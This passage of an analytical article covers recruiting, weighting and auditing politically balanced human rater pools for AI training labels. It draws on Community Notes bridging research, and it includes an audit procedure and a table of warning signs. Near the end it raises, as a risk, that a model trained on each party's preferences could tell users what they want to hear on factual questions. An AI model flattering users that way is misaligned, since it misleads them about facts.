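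Choosing more skilled raters mainly reduces noise. Allen and colleagues restricted their balanced crowds to the half of raters who knew more about politics, or the half who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking. As with their all-Democrat crowds, there was no significant gain with 26 raters, but about half as many raters were needed to match the fact-checkers. The formula gives the same pattern. If skilled raters have half the noise variance, nine of them reduce noise as much as 18 ordinary ones, but the offset doesn't change. So it makes sense to balance the pool first and then pick the more skilled applicants from each party, especially for small panels.

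Choosing the raters who best match professionals, without balancing the pool politically, could make it very one-sided. In the experiment by Resnick and colleagues, among raters who searched, it took 2.13 liberals but 5.48 conservatives to match one journalist.

Party may also be the wrong thing to balance. *Two Fault Lines* analyzes 212.9 million Community Notes ratings and finds a second division, largely separate from left and right, which it interprets as trust in institutions. For notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine, this division predicted ratings better than the left-right one. A pool with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could still contain far too many people who trust health agencies, or far too few. Recruiters could detect this by asking a few questions about trust. Balancing by belief in the disputed claim would be a mistake, though, because it would give half the places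 to people who hold a false belief, however rare that belief is.

A developer should also limit how many items each person rates. In the experiment by Resnick and colleagues, the median rater judged 14 articles, but one person in the group without research judged 352 of the 368. Conservatives were harder to recruit, so the typical conservative rated more articles than the typical liberal. If a few people supply most of one party's ratings, their personal quirks will look like the party's opinion.

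### Averages and votes

Averaging is the simplest way to combine ratings, and it keeps information about how strongly raters feel, which a majority vote discards. With a majority vote, the label is correct if 40% of the pool prefers a false answer and wrong if 60% do, and in both cases it hides how divided the raters were.

Some schemes give certain raters more weight, and confidence is one possible basis. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right, and keeping only judgments with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. But weighting votes by confidence improved accuracy no more than simple voting did, and on a disputed political claim, the most confident raters may be those most committed to a side.

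Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are, after allowing for their leniency and viewpoint. Raters who often disagree with the majority keep their influence if they disagree consistently. This weighting predicted new Community Notes ratings better than X's own method. But in the 18-rater example, it would reduce only the 0.18 that comes from noise. A party whose members all overrate the same answers is perfectly predictable, so the weighting would not remove its offset.

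### Agreement across groups

A developer could instead require agreement between the parties, as the bridging algorithm on Community Notes does. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) uses a simpler version, which counts a social media post as bridging if it scores at least 3 from each of two groups. The Community Notes algorithm, introduced in *Birdwatch* (2022), also ignores notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, and it rejects notes whose position is too far to either side.

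Bridging works badly when one side is wrong. Suppose a note corrects a false claim popular in party A. On a scale from 0 to 1, party B's raters give the note 0.9 and party A's give it 0.2. If the average level is 0.4 and the two groups are the same size and equally far from the center, the note's helpfulness is 0.55 − 0.4 = 0.15. The note stays hidden because it needs 0.40, which it would reach only if party A's rating rose to 0.7. The people who believe the false claim can therefore block its correction. Bridging would also pass a false note that both parties like.

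The record of Community Notes fits this. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
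| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, X showed 39% of notes about scams and impersonation, which have few defenders in either party. Some election notes may have failed because they were bad, but *Community Notes* cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation did not win enough agreement to appear.

Disagreements other than left versus right can also keep a note hidden. *Two Fault Lines* looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left and right. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division over trust in institutions, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most such division.

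A paid pool could avoid some of these problems because a developer can assign each answer to enough people from both parties, whereas volunteers choose what to rate. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the algorithm on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were really helpful. When all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes and neither group was polarized, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When ratings were as sparse and uneven as they are on X, it missed more than 40% under every condition they tried. It did better when raters judged notes from the opposing side.

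Even so, assigning raters well would not remove the veto. Agreement between the parties is some evidence that an answer is right, especially if the raters searched separately and found different sources. When raters still disagree after research, a developer should send the item to whoever sets the reference answers, because choosing the answer that offends neither party could favor a vague answer over a correct one.

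### How to audit the pool

An audit has to show whether research makes ratings more accurate, and for whom. One workable procedure has five steps:

1. Mix known-answer items into ordinary work without marking them. Use equal numbers of true and false claims that suit each party, and replace them regularly so that raters don't learn to recognize them.
2. Randomly assign some raters to judge these items without research and others to judge them with it.
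3. For each party, report accuracy, discernment and the concordance effect, next to the partisan gap. Do this separately for raters with and without research.
4. Keep a log of each rater's search terms, the link they relied on and the time they took.
5. Show some raters the same item again a few weeks later.

The log can be simple. Resnick and colleagues had raters paste in only their search terms and best link, which is far less intrusive than the browser extension that many participants abandoned in the last experiment by Aslett and colleagues. A developer can then see how many raters copied the AI answer's wording in their searches and how many links lead back to one original source.

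Showing raters the same item more than once tests whether they have a stable judgment to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of an annotator who scores a correct factual explanation 89 one time and 15 another. If two raters were this inconsistent, a difference between their scores would be very weak evidence about their politics.

The audit also needs enough judgments. If each party makes 200 judgments of each kind of claim, the margin of error is about 7 points for a share near 50% and about 10 points for the difference between two shares. A sample this size could detect a concordance effect of 20 points, but not a fall from 20 to 15. The true margins are wider if a few people supply many of the judgments.

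The known answers must come from outside the pool. Community Notes removes raters whose judgments often differ from the consensus. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, this filter caught most bad raters when they were rare. Once about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, they shifted the consensus itself, and the filter stopped working.

Reporting the gap alone can hide a serious failure. Suppose research changes the offsets in the 18-rater example from −0.4 and +1.2 to +0.6 and +1.0, because both parties found the same misleading page. The gap shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.4, but the balanced panel's squared error grows from 0.34 to 0.82. Other patterns should also worry a developer:

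| Sign of trouble | Likely cause | What to check or change |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rises while accuracy falls | Both parties relied on the same bad source | Trace the links in the log, and have raters search separately |
| Raters reject more false claims but also more true ones | General suspicion, perhaps because finding a flaw is less work than confirming a source | Pay equally for correctly accepting and correctly rejecting |
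| Accuracy improves only on claims that suit the other party | Raters check only unwelcome answers | Require a source for every rating |
| One party's accuracy falls on many claims about one topic | Poor sources, or a slanted answer key | Have experts from outside the first panel review the key |
| One party's raters quit more often when they have to search | The pool is no longer balanced | Compare everyone who was assigned to search, and recruit replacements |
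| Minority ratings drift towards the majority, but the links do not change | Raters are guessing the expected answer | Hide other people's ratings, and stop rewarding agreement |

### Keeping disagreement in the data

Raters in even a well-run pool will sometimes stay divided, and the usual training method treats their disagreement as noise. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) explains that most methods assume all the ratings come from a single underlying set of preferences.

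Averaging ratings across parties can hide partisan disagreement. If half of all raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, raters in both parties may be evenly split because the evidence is thin, or 90% of party A and 10% of party B may prefer answer 1. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings gives the two answers equal scores in both cases. Separate reward models for each party would also score them equally in the first case, but in the second, each model would score that party's preferred answer 2.2 points higher. Only the second case calls for a closer look at what each party's raters read.

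The developer can make this distinction later only if it has kept the individual ratings, along with each rater's group, the evidence they used and whether they did research. With those records, it can also recalculate the labels without paying for new ratings if an official figure is revised or the answer key turns out to be slanted.

Some evidence suggests that models benefit from this information too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe research in which models that preserved individual annotators' perspectives could outperform majority voting on subjective tasks. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites a finding that majority voting can under-represent some social groups.

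These arguments are strongest for questions of taste and value, and applying them to questions of fact could do harm. A model that learned what each party believes could tell its members what they want to hear. *Position* (2026), which supports training on diverse values, notes that the leading proposals for doing so accept the need for constraints. For factual questions, the obvious constraint is that a record of who disagreed should never be used to count a wrong answer as right for some users. It can instead be used to teach the model when to explain its evidence more fully or admit that the evidence is weak.

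Keeping these records also creates a privacy risk, because they link named or traceable workers to their political views. A developer would have to protect this information, and some raters may refuse to give it. If more people in one party refuse, the pool becomes unbalanced again. Replacing names with codes and storing only broad political groups would reduce the risk and still provide enough information to calculate every figure in the audit.
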